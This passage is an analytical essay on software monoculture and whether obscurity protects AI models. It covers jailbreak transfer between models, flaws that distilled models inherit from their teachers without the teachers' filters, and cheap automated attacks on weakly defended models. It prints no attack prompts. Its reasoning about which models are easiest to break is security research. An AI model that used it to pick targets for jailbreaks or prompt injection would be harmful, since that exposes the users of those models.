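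An attacker might be able to choose from five equally capable models, four of which resist his attempts 99% of the time and one only 20% of the time. If he tries each model once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one fails to resist is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.2), or about 81%. Making the first four models perfect would only reduce this to 80%. If the weak model is obscure, its obscurity no longer protects anyone once he has found it.

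Popularity could still affect jailbreaks indirectly, because the people who discover them are often not the people who misuse them. Allodi and colleagues point out that an attacker's reward can be admiration on a hacker forum, and a jailbreak for a famous model probably brings more of it. People who sell jailbreaks also want many customers. Famous models may therefore attract more people trying to find new jailbreaks, even though misusers have no reason to prefer a model for its fame. Popular models also tend to be capable, so misusers can seem to choose them for their popularity when they want their capability.

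### Particular victims and cheaper attacks

The economics of large numbers applies only to attackers who don't care whom they hit. O'Donnell told Greenberg that a system controlling Iranian centrifuges is clearly a more valuable target than "Grandma's PC". Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need a few victims who are worth far more than average, and need to be able to identify them. A spy who wants a minister's emails has to attack whatever assistant the minister uses, even if few other people use it. At the time of Flashback, Farrow described another piece of Mac malware, SabPub, which attackers used to spy on particular people.

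Popularity still matters somewhat to these attackers. *Software Updates Strategies a Quantitative Evaluation against Advanced Persistent Threats* cites reports that the specialist groups behind targeted attacks often reuse tools and vulnerabilities. An unusual system may at least force them to build something new. Most people aren't valuable enough to single out, and obscurity has protected them mainly because attacking a system with few users cost more than it earned.

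Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could remove this protection by finding and exploiting flaws themselves. An attacker could look for thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users each, instead of one difficult flaw in a product with millions. They report that the models of early 2025 could already find and exploit simple vulnerabilities in little-used software, but were still worse than human experts at harder ones.

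In the earlier example, an attack on a small program cost $1,000 to develop and earned one cent per user, so the attacker needed 100,000 users to break even. If automation reduced the cost to $50, he would need only 5,000. The large program would still be the more profitable target, but an attacker who automates the work can attack both. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 for breaking Grok 4.5 suggests that attacks on weakly defended AI models can already be cheap to develop. An injection would still have to reach the model's users, which may be harder when there are few of them.

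Language models can also raise the profit from each victim, which lowers the break-even point further. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, and made fewer mistakes. Running the model cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. Carlini and colleagues say some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but they expect this to change as models get cheaper. An obscure product with weak defences would then lose most of the safety it got from being a small target.

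## The argument that a shared model makes many systems fail at once

Society could be worse off if everyone relied on the same popular model, even one that is harder to break than any of its rivals and attacked no more often. A flaw in that model could affect every product that uses it at the same time. Security researchers use the term "monoculture" when many systems share a component and therefore its flaws. The term comes from farming. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, gives the example of the Irish potato famine of 1845–49, when a single disease ruined the crop because farmers had planted only one variety.

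### The 2003 report on Microsoft

The best-known case against monoculture in computing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security experts. It cited estimates that Windows had 94% of the American consumer market and more than 97% of the market overall. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case against the company, but said the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

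Geer and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between random faults and attacks. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down by chance, but if both have the same flaw, an attack that can reach both will make the spare fail too. They concluded that only a different kind of computer protects against such an attack. They pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

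Geer and colleagues reasoned from principle and a few recent worms, and didn't compare a uniform network with a diverse one. They also combined two complaints about Microsoft, that Windows had too many flaws and that too many people depended on it. They estimated that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors. Because they expected complexity to grow with the square of the amount of code, they assumed it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. If that was right, people had a reason to avoid Windows even if hardly anyone else used it. The argument about monoculture would apply even to a much better product, since one serious flaw could still make many systems fail at once.

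### One hundred firms

In a hypothetical example, 100 firms each rely on an AI model and each have a 5% chance of being compromised in a year. In the first case, every firm uses a different model, and the models' flaws are unrelated. In the second, all the firms share one model, so any attack that works against one firm works against the others.

| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
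| Expected number of firms compromised | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no firm is compromised | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are | less than 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 5% |

If the harm adds up from firm to firm, the two cases are equally bad on average, but often it doesn't. When five banks stop working, their customers can use other banks, but when all 100 stop, there are no other banks to use.

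Suppose each compromised firm loses $1 million, and society loses another $1 billion if all 100 fail together. The expected loss is then $5 million a year with independent models and $55 million with a shared one. If the shared model is five times harder to break, its yearly chance of compromise falls from 5% to 1%, and an average of one firm a year is compromised instead of five. The expected loss is still $11 million, more than twice as much as with the weaker independent models. The shared model has the lower expected loss only when its chance of compromise is below about 0.45%.

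The result depends heavily on the extra billion. Without it, the shared model is clearly better. The shared model also does better when a single break-in is a disaster, for example if all 100 firms hold the same secret, because the chance that at least one firm is compromised is 1% with the shared model and 99.4% with independent models.

Under the proposed 50% limit, two unrelated models might each serve 50 firms. By the same arithmetic, the chance of losing all 100 would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half of them would rise from 5% to 9.75%. Geer and colleagues overstated the benefit when they wrote that the limit "would moot monoculture risk". Schneier, one of the seven authors, later decided that two systems are "little better than one". That seems too pessimistic if the danger is total failure, but if losing half the firms is already a catastrophe, two systems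 seem worse than one.

Real systems fall between the two columns of the table. Schneier notes that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion potential targets, partly because computers with the same operating system had different settings and defences. Firms that share an AI model also give it different instructions, tools and filters, so an attack that works on one firm may fail on the next. An attacker also usually has to deliver the attack to each firm's product separately, whereas a worm spreads by itself.

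### Sharing an algorithm when nobody attacks it

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an attack or any other shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked available candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list.

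Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates, one good and two equally bad. Each firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 52%, 30% and 18%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the good candidate 82% of the time.

If both firms do their own ranking instead, the first to choose gets the good candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm uses its own ranking, which puts her above the remaining bad candidate 65% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%. This is slightly higher than when both firms use the algorithm, because having a second, separate ranking helps slightly more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

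Each firm still has a reason to switch to the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good candidate 41% of the time by using it too and 40.6% of the time by doing its own ranking. If its rival does its own ranking, the figures are 42.75% and 41.25%. Both firms therefore switch, and each firm's chance of getting the good candidate falls from 41.25% to 41%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any accuracy the firms start with, if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm does harm. In the example, an algorithm that put the good candidate first 60% of the time and second 30% would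 leave both firms better off.

This suggests how companies could drift into a monoculture while each makes a sensible choice, because a company picking an AI model considers its own risk and ignores how its choice affects everyone else's. None of this shows that a shared model is easier to attack.

Later work makes the hiring problem look less serious. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a similar hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Raghavan himself has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. His paper with Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), points out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms employers use. This defence doesn't carry over to security, because the number of victims isn't fixed.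 An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared model may be able to compromise all 100 firms instead of one.

### Why different models can have the same flaws

The example of the 100 firms assumed that different models have unrelated flaws, which may not hold even for models bought from different companies. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that rival developers train on overlapping public data, start from common base models and evaluate their models with the same tests.

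Ghanem considers one model that writes a program and another that checks it. Let *b* be the chance that the first model makes a mistake on a particular task, and *t* the chance that the second model misses that mistake. The overall chance that a mistake gets through is

**average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t***

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to have trouble with the same tasks. For example, if both averages are 10% and the models' weaknesses are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. But if both models have trouble only with the same fifth of the tasks, and each fails half the time on those, 5% of tasks do (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The second model is then still useful, but much less than its 90% detection rate suggests.

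Some direct evidence supports this argument. Ghanem describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed on the same inputs, although a majority vote among three of them cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. Neither study had passed peer review when Ghanem cited it, and both measured ordinary mistakes. The studies suggest that using a mix of models helps, but less than the number of models implies.

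The corresponding problem for attacks is transfer, in which an attack made for one model works against another. Ghanem cites Demontis and colleagues, who found that attacks transfer better between models that share more of their structure. Two models with different names and owners can therefore be close to a monoculture if they share much of their structure.

### Systemic adversarial robustness

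Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure how much a group of models shares the same flaws. In their measure, an attacker has to break a chosen fraction of a pool of *M* models. If *k* is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break that fraction, the pool's systemic adversarial robustness is *k*/*M*. A low value means that the models share many flaws.

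Suppose the attacker wants to break all six models in a pool. If one attack breaks them all, the value is 1/6, or about 0.17. If one attack breaks four models and a second breaks the other two, the value is 2/6, or about 0.33. If every model needs its own attack, the value is 1. A tester who attacked each model separately could report the same attack success rate in all three cases, because all six models are breakable in each.

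Finding the true minimum is usually impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. The number of attacks they find is an upper bound, because a better search might break the same models with fewer.

They used the measure to test the effect of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They began with 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. When all 20 learned from labels produced by a single "teacher" model, an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct attacks to break 85% of them, although the success rate of attacks on individual programs barely changed.

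They then turned to language models. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama. The other had eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the original models with versions distilled from DeepSeek's R1 model, and with versions that had then also been through distillation from Claude Opus 4.6. For 100 harmful requests, they estimated how many attacks it took on average to get every model in the pool to comply:

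| | Six-model pool | Eight-model pool |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 5.408 |
| After distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 4.072 |
| After further distillation from Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.728 | 3.824 |

The number of attacks fell by 47% in the six-model pool and 29% in the eight-model pool. Of the two teachers, Claude accounted for most of the fall in the six-model pool and DeepSeek-R1 for most of it in the eight-model pool. The six original models already shared many flaws before they had a common teacher, perhaps because five of them belong to one family. On average, about 1.2 attacks were enough to break half of the six.

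Distillation may have given the models the same flaws, or it may only have weakened each model's refusals, so that more attacks of every kind worked. In either case, an attacker would need fewer attacks to break every model in the pool.

A third pool, of ten small models, gives some evidence that weaker refusals don't fully explain the drop in systemic robustness. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 reduced the pool's systemic robustness by 15.0% but the average robustness of its individual models by only 5.3%. However, these percentages come from different scales, and a modest weakening of each model could produce a larger fall in the number of attacks needed. A better test would compare students of one teacher with students that each had a different teacher but the same amount of extra training.

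The paper is a preprint and its pools are small. Its main results come from one family of automated attacks, although the appendix reports the same trend with others. The six original models had no safety training, so the results provide little evidence about how distillation affects a carefully defended model. The paper is also inconsistent on some details, such as whether the Claude teacher was Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It makes a good case that the number of distinct attacks is worth measuring, but the exact figures may not hold for other models.

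### What an obscure model can inherit

If distillation does pass on flaws, a model with few users may have flaws that attackers already know from a popular one. A model distilled from Claude or DeepSeek-R1 could be vulnerable to the same attacks as its teacher, even if its developer chose a different design, gave it a new name and sold it to at most a few hundred customers.

If an attack on a popular model also worked on an obscure one, the obscure model would lose much of the protection that a small market share gives. The attacker would already have developed the attack, so even a small return would justify reusing it.

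The student could also inherit the original model's flaws without its defences. A provider's filters run on its own servers, outside the model, so training on the model's answers doesn't copy them. If the provider later trains its model to resist a new jailbreak, an obscure student that learned from the older version remains vulnerable to that jailbreak, which anyone can look up.

The experiments don't yet prove this inheritance. The students in the pools of language models became easier to break together, but the pools included neither teacher, so the experiments didn't test whether attacks on Claude or DeepSeek-R1 also work on the students. Some probably do, but the rate could be low, especially when the student has a very different design.

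Having few users is therefore poor evidence that a model's flaws are unfamiliar. Knowing which base model the developer started from and whose outputs it used for training would be more useful, though developers don't always disclose this. A little-used model with its own data and design would be more likely to add diversity, but it could still be easy to break.

### The cost of diversity

Schneier's later essay also argues that critics of monoculture understate the cost of diversity. A company that runs two operating systems needs people who understand both, and he thinks one system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less skilled staff have configured. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* gives cost as the main reason almost every American company uses a single operating system and a single email server. Three years after the report on Microsoft, eWeek's *IT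 Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that businesses were betting that diversification would cost more than it returned. A company that adds a second AI model likewise has to test it, write instructions for it and watch for its particular failures.

Using several different models can also make a company easier to attack if each one gives attackers another way in. Suppose a company gives five independent models access to the same data, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If an attacker needs to break only one, the chance of losing the data is 22.6%, compared with 5% for a single model. If the models instead check one another, so that an attacker has to break all five, the chance falls to about one in 3.2 million.

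Someone who wants to misuse a model needs to jailbreak only one, so a hundred weak models would serve them better than one strong model. The argument against monoculture is much more convincing for prompt injection, where a shared flaw exposes the users of many products at once.

A monoculture is also easier to manage. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, accepted two policies as reasonable. An organisation can make all its systems alike so it can manage their risks consistently, or make them different so some survive an attack. The first policy looks better for hosted AI models than it did for Windows. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that Slammer used six months before the worm appeared, but many users hadn't installed it. The provider of a hosted model can install a fix for everybody, although this doesn't help against an attack the provider hasn't noticed.

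Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Everyone uses the same program, but each copy differs slightly, for example in how it arranges its memory, so an attack built for one copy may fail on another. It isn't clear how well this would work for language models, because a jailbreak written in ordinary language doesn't depend on memory layout and may survive small changes to the model. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) warn that even in ordinary software, the amount of protection diversity provides is hard to measure reliably.

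Training models that fail independently can also require more data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often several models that learn from one dataset all make the same mistake. If the mistakes come from randomness in training, retraining can produce a model that gets the answer right. But if the dataset contains no example of a rare case, all the models may fail on it however many times the developer retrains them.

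For instance, if the rare case makes up one example in 1,000, a random dataset of 1,000 examples misses it about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 misses it about 0.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems this extra data is unavoidable. They study ordinary errors, but a small developer that can't afford to collect its own data may have a similar problem with attacks. Distillation is a cheap substitute for that data, but it passes the teacher model's flaws on to the new model.

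## Whether popular software has more flaws or only more reported ones

If wide use makes software more secure, popular programs should have fewer flaws than obscure ones. Researchers can test this against decades of records. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists each reported vulnerability under its own number, and the American government's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score. But these records include only flaws that someone has found and reported, and people look much harder at some programs than at others.

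### What a count of reports measures

The number of reported vulnerabilities in a program depends on how many flaws it has and on how likely people are to notice them:

**reported flaws = flaws present × chance that somebody finds and records each flaw**

In an invented example, a popular program has 10 flaws and an obscure one has 40.

| | Popular program | Obscure program |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 10 | 40 |
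| Chance that somebody finds and records each | 80% | 5% |
| Reported flaws | 8 | 2 |
| Unreported flaws | 2 | 38 |

Suppose a popular program has a quarter as many flaws as an obscure one, but each flaw is 16 times as likely to be found and reported. The popular program would have four times as many reports, so someone who compared only the reports would choose the obscure program, which has more flaws. To estimate flaws from reports, a researcher needs to know how much more likely a flaw is to be found and reported in one program than in the other, and this is very hard to measure.

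A difference that large can arise just from the number of people looking. If each person who examines a program has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, and *n* people examine it independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% for 5 people and 80% for 160. Doubling the 160 to 320 raises the chance to 96%, which increases the popular program's expected reports by about a fifth. Doubling the 5 to 10 nearly doubles the obscure program's. Report counts are therefore a reasonable guide to the real number of flaws when many people have examined all the programs, but a bad one when comparing a popular program with an obscure one.

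In practice, the chance of discovery can be tiny. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Elder and colleagues on OpenMRS, a medical records system. Elder's team used five techniques and found 1,047 vulnerabilities, while the CVE catalogue listed 11 at the time. Some of the 1,047 may be too minor for anyone to report, but even if nine out of ten were, the catalogue would contain only about a tenth of the rest.

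People also find flaws without recording them as vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues cite a study in which 39.4% of the vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) appeared in bug reports but not in the usual vulnerability databases. For MySQL, a database program, the figure was 62.2%. Both programs are very widely used, so popularity evidently doesn't guarantee good records.

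The gap looks just as large across a whole collection of software. In *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021) scanned 197,726 packages of reusable Python code with a static analysis tool, which searches code for risky patterns without running it. The tool raised about 749,000 warnings, with at least one in 46% of the packages. Zahan and colleagues found reported vulnerabilities in only 589 of about 191,000 Python packages, or 0.3%.

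Much of this difference comes from false alarms. The tool flags some ordinary code, such as a line that lets a program start other programs, and nobody checked whether the warnings pointed to real vulnerabilities. But if one in 50 of the packages with a warning had a real vulnerability, that would still be three times the number with a recorded vulnerability.

### Direct tests of popularity

A researcher can avoid reporting bias by examining every program in the same way. Siavvas, Jankovic and colleagues did this for 20 Java libraries (packages that other programs use) in *Is Popularity an Indicator of Software Security?* (2018). They ran a static-analysis tool over about 2 million lines of code, ranked the libraries by warnings per thousand lines, and compared that ranking with the libraries' ranking by downloads.

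The more popular libraries tended to score slightly worse on security. The correlation between popularity and security was −0.17, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The p-value was 0.45, so a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance almost half the time. Siavvas and colleagues conclude that popularity may not be a reliable sign of security.

The test by Siavvas and colleagues was weak. With 20 libraries, a correlation must be about 0.45 or stronger to be statistically significant, so they would probably have missed a moderate effect. They also chose the 20 most popular libraries that their tools could analyse, and we can learn little about obscure libraries by comparing very popular ones with slightly less popular ones. Some of the warnings they counted as security-related were about slow code, which usually has nothing to do with security.

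*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) used a far larger sample but went back to counting reports. It covered 381,993 packages written in PHP, a language for building websites. Only 777 of these, about 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability. More than half of the 777 had exactly one, while 93 had nine or more.

They also had seven numbers for each package. Six measured popularity: installs, packages that depend on it, packages that suggest it, and its stars, watchers and copies on GitHub, where most of the development happens. The seventh was the number of versions its developers had released. On average, packages with a reported vulnerability scored higher on all seven.

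The relationship is real but weak. In Ruohonen and Ramadan's model, all seven numbers together explained about 4.5% of the variation in how many vulnerabilities people had reported in each package. Packages with reports had more installs on average, but the coefficient for installs was negative, which means that of two packages with the same number of stars, watchers, releases and so on, the one with more installs tended to have slightly fewer reports.

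Ruohonen and Ramadan attribute this to the overlap between the seven numbers, which makes any single coefficient hard to interpret. They are probably right, but reports may also come from attention to a package rather than from use alone. Stars and watchers show that people are interested in a package, while installs can increase automatically because some other program needs it. If attention is what leads to reports, a package with many installs and few stars would have fewer reports than its use suggests. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is heavily downloaded but little known, could be in a similar position.

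### What the classification results mean

Ruohonen and Ramadan also tested whether an algorithm could tell, from the seven numbers, which packages had ever had a reported vulnerability. Because so few had, an algorithm that always answered "no" would be right 99.8% of the time. They therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

**balanced accuracy = (share of packages with reports that the algorithm identifies + share of packages without reports that it clears) / 2**

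Always answering "no" scores 0% on the first share and 100% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. They tried three standard algorithms, and trained each on data that they had balanced in four different ways to make up for the shortage of packages with reports. The best results for each algorithm were:

| Algorithm | Number of releases only | Releases and average popularity | All seven numbers |
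|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.820 |
| Boosted logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| Random forest | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.825 |

All three algorithms did best with all seven numbers, and Ruohonen and Ramadan take this as support for the hypothesis that popularity is linked to insecurity. The support is weaker than the last column suggests, because when they averaged the six measures of popularity, every algorithm's best score fell below its score with the number of releases alone. Popularity helped only when the algorithms could treat each measure separately. The number of releases alone also accounted for most of the algorithms' performance, perhaps because packages with many releases tend to be older, so people have had more time to introduce flaws and to find them.

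Even the best score would be of little use to someone choosing a package. If the algorithm were right about 84% of the packages in each group, it would correctly flag about 650 of the 777 packages with reports, but also about 61,000 of the 381,216 without any. Only about one in 94 flagged packages would have a reported vulnerability.

Ruohonen and Ramadan warn against treating the reports as a measure of insecurity. A PHP package picked at random would almost certainly have no reported flaws, but they doubt that 381,216 packages are all free of security problems. They suspect that developers are simply more likely to review popular packages.

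The link between a package's popularity and its number of reported flaws could grow stronger even if the code of popular packages improves. Some funders use popularity to decide which open-source projects get money for security audits, and some researchers use it to decide which projects to scan. Both practices find flaws in popular packages and leave obscure ones unexamined.

Ruohonen and Ramadan say the evidence about popularity now conflicts. But the Java and PHP studies measured different things, so both could be right. Popular packages could have about as many flaws per line of code as their rivals and still have more reports because more people check them. Longer programs can also contain more flaws, which affects a count of reports but not a count of warnings per thousand lines.

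Older studies agree with the PHP result. Ruohonen and Ramadan cite two studies of Debian, a version of Linux, and one of WordPress plugins, all of which link wide use to more reported bugs and vulnerabilities. In one of the Debian studies, Herraiz and colleagues (2011) argued that a package's popularity limits how many defects people report, regardless of how many it has. The WordPress study, *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software* (2018), mentions a guess by practitioners that as many as 99% of plugins could be vulnerable. If that is roughly right, a list of plugins with reported flaws mostly shows which plugins somebody has examined.

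Some evidence favours popular software. Earlier research cited in the WordPress study found that more popular websites were more likely to use basic security features. Butler, O'Keeffe and Dash (2024), in *Links Between Package Popularity, Criticality, and Security in Software Ecosystems*, found a moderate positive correlation between popularity and security among both Python and JavaScript packages. This correlation doesn't show that popularity improves security, since developers may also prefer packages that already look well maintained. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that popular packages are generally less secure.

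### Good practices and bad records

Reporting bias can make careful developers look careless. Zahan and colleagues studied 2,422 Python and JavaScript packages using Scorecard, a tool that scores software projects out of 10 on their security practices. For example, it checks whether someone reviews code changes before the project accepts them and whether the project has a written security policy.

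Zahan and colleagues expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but they found the opposite. Each extra point was associated with about half a reported vulnerability more. The relationship was weak, with the score explaining only 4% of the variation.

One suggested explanation for the link between good security practices and reported flaws is popularity. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads, and an average of 427 other packages depended directly on each one. Packages with so many users are more likely to be tested and attacked, which can lead to reports of flaws. Their developers may also have more reason to adopt good practices. Popularity could therefore increase both the use of good practices and the number of reported flaws, even if the practices don't cause any flaws.

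The choice of packages may also have contributed, because every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability. If good practices had kept some packages free of flaws, the study would have left out the packages where those practices had worked best.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, later repeated the work with 146,951 JavaScript packages, including many without reported vulnerabilities. They compared packages with similar numbers of downloads, contributors and dependencies, and of similar size and age. This time, packages with above-average practices had about 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities. (The average was 16.4, but half the packages had one or none, so a few packages with very large numbers account for most of the total.)

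The 2025 study has a better sample than the 2022 study and takes popularity into account, but the two counted different things. The 2022 study counted every vulnerability reported in a package. The 2025 study counted only unfixed vulnerabilities, including those in the other packages that a project relies on. A package with 12 reported vulnerabilities, all fixed, would count as 12 in the 2022 study and possibly zero in the 2025 study. Well-run packages may therefore get more reports and still have fewer known, unfixed flaws at any given time.

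For someone choosing software, the number of open vulnerabilities is the more useful of the two, because attackers can't use a flaw once the developers have fixed it and the user has installed the update. But this number leaves out flaws nobody has found, so it is zero for an abandoned package that no one has ever examined.

Zahan and Williams held popularity constant, so their result is about practices and shows little about the effect of popularity itself. This result would favour popular packages if their developers followed good practices more often, but popularity doesn't guarantee that they do. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021), for example, found no sign that packages with more dependents release security fixes any better.

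### Users, developers and reviewers

Users, developers and reviewers affect security differently, though people who cite Linus's law often count them all together as "eyeballs". Users come across flaws while using a program, and developers fix flaws but also create them. Reviewers look for flaws in other people's code, usually before its release. A program can have millions of users and two developers, or hundreds of developers whose work hardly anyone reviews.

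Meneely and Williams tested whether Linus's law holds for developers in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). They compared known vulnerabilities in the kernel of one version of Red Hat's Linux with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. They suggest that having too many developers work on a file may make it less secure.

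*Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software* (Meneely and Williams, 2010) extended an earlier analysis of the Linux kernel with 18 months of newly discovered vulnerabilities and two more programs, the PHP language and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. In all three, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer developers.

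These results don't show that adding a developer makes a file less secure, because the files that the most developers work on are probably the largest and most complicated, and they also get the most changes. Suppose every change has a 1% chance of adding a vulnerability, no matter who makes it. A file that two developers have changed 10 times has about a 10% chance of being vulnerable, and a file that 20 developers have changed 200 times has about an 87% chance. The second file is about nine times as likely to be vulnerable, even though the number of developers has no effect in this example.

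Meneely and Williams also did not test the effect of the number of users, because they compared files within the same kernel, where that number does not vary from file to file. Their results count against the idea that more contributors always make code safer, but they are compatible with the idea that more users do.

The best test of whether more reviewers make code safer comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely and colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found only after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have one of these vulnerabilities, even after accounting for file size.

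Here too, the number of reviewers may be a sign of danger rather than a cause of it, since developers have good reason to ask more people to check a risky change. But the researchers also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This fits Viega's explanation for the holes in Mailman, that few programmers know what a security flaw looks like. Adding reviewers won't help if they wouldn't recognise the flaw either.

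Zahan and Williams found a similar pattern for whole packages. Most of the practices they focused on were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities, but packages that used code review more had more of them. Reviewers may find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed, or projects may adopt reviews because their code is complicated. In either case, review could still be useful, but its benefits would be hard to measure by counting vulnerabilities.

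### Open and closed source

People who cite Linus's law often have open-source software in mind, but a program can be open source without having many users. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used programs, eight open source and nine closed, including web browsers, email programs, office software, web servers, databases and operating systems. Because all 17 were popular, the comparison shows what openness might add to security when a program already has many users.

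Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity between vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source programs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical vulnerability scored 5.7 in the open programs and 6.8 in the closed ones (p = 0.11). The typical share of highly severe vulnerabilities was 30% in the open programs and 46% in the closed ones (p = 0.06). With so few programs, though, the tests could easily have missed a real difference, and both results favour open source.

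The number of reported vulnerabilities varied widely between similar programs. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 and the open-source browser Firefox 2 came out within a week of each other in October 2006. By January 2009, the database listed 74 vulnerabilities for Internet Explorer and 167 for Firefox, although Internet Explorer had the larger market share. Among office programs, the closed-source Microsoft Office 2003 had 99 and the open-source OpenOffice 2 had 19. The web servers were almost equal, with 83 for Microsoft's and 80 for the open-source Apache.

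The number of reported flaws therefore doesn't simply follow the number of users. Firefox may have had more flaws, or its public code may have made them easier to find, or its developers may have been more willing to announce them. Schryen warns that such counts aren't a fair way to compare security, because they also depend on a program's size and how attractive it is to people who search for flaws.

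In 12 of the 17 programs, new reports arrived at a roughly constant rate. The rate should have fallen if people had been running out of flaws to find, unless more people were looking. Schryen saw no clear difference in this respect between open and closed programs. He also saw none between open programs that accepted code from any volunteer, as Raymond recommended, and those controlled by a small group.

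Programs differed more in the share of their published flaws that had no patch (a released fix). The typical share was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones, but Microsoft's products ranged from 4% for Office 2003 to 66% for Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concludes that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open. Both Microsoft products had an enormous number of users, so the number of users can't explain the difference between them either.

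### What carries over to AI models

Reporting bias probably affects AI models at least as much as ordinary software, since breaking a famous model brings more attention than breaking an obscure one. If a website lists 50 jailbreaks for one model and none for another, the second model may be very secure, or nobody may have tried to break it. Lack of testing is usually the more likely explanation for the many models on Hugging Face that hardly anyone downloads.

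AI testers can avoid this problem by trying the same attacks on a popular model and an obscure one and comparing the success rates, since most language models accept ordinary text. The attacks have to be new to both developers. Siavvas and colleagues did something similar when they ran one tool over 20 libraries, but a tester can see whether an attack on a model worked, whereas a warning from static analysis may be a false alarm.

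Counting flaws makes less sense for a model than for a program. The formula at the start of this section assumes that a program has a definite number of flaws, but a model's jailbreaks may never run out, as Google has warned, and it isn't clear what counts as a single jailbreak. If somebody rewords a jailbreak in 100 ways, a database could record 1 flaw or 100. Attack success rates and the effort needed to find a working attack are better measures of how hard a model is to break, because they don't depend on how the database counts.

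Old reports also become less useful when a model changes. A CVE entry usually names the versions of a program that have the flaw, and it remains true of those versions. The provider of a hosted model can change its filters without notice, so a jailbreak that worked in March may fail in April. A popular hosted model could therefore accumulate many reported jailbreaks, most of which no longer work. An old jailbreak for an open-weight model still works on every copy that hasn't been replaced or protected with new filters.

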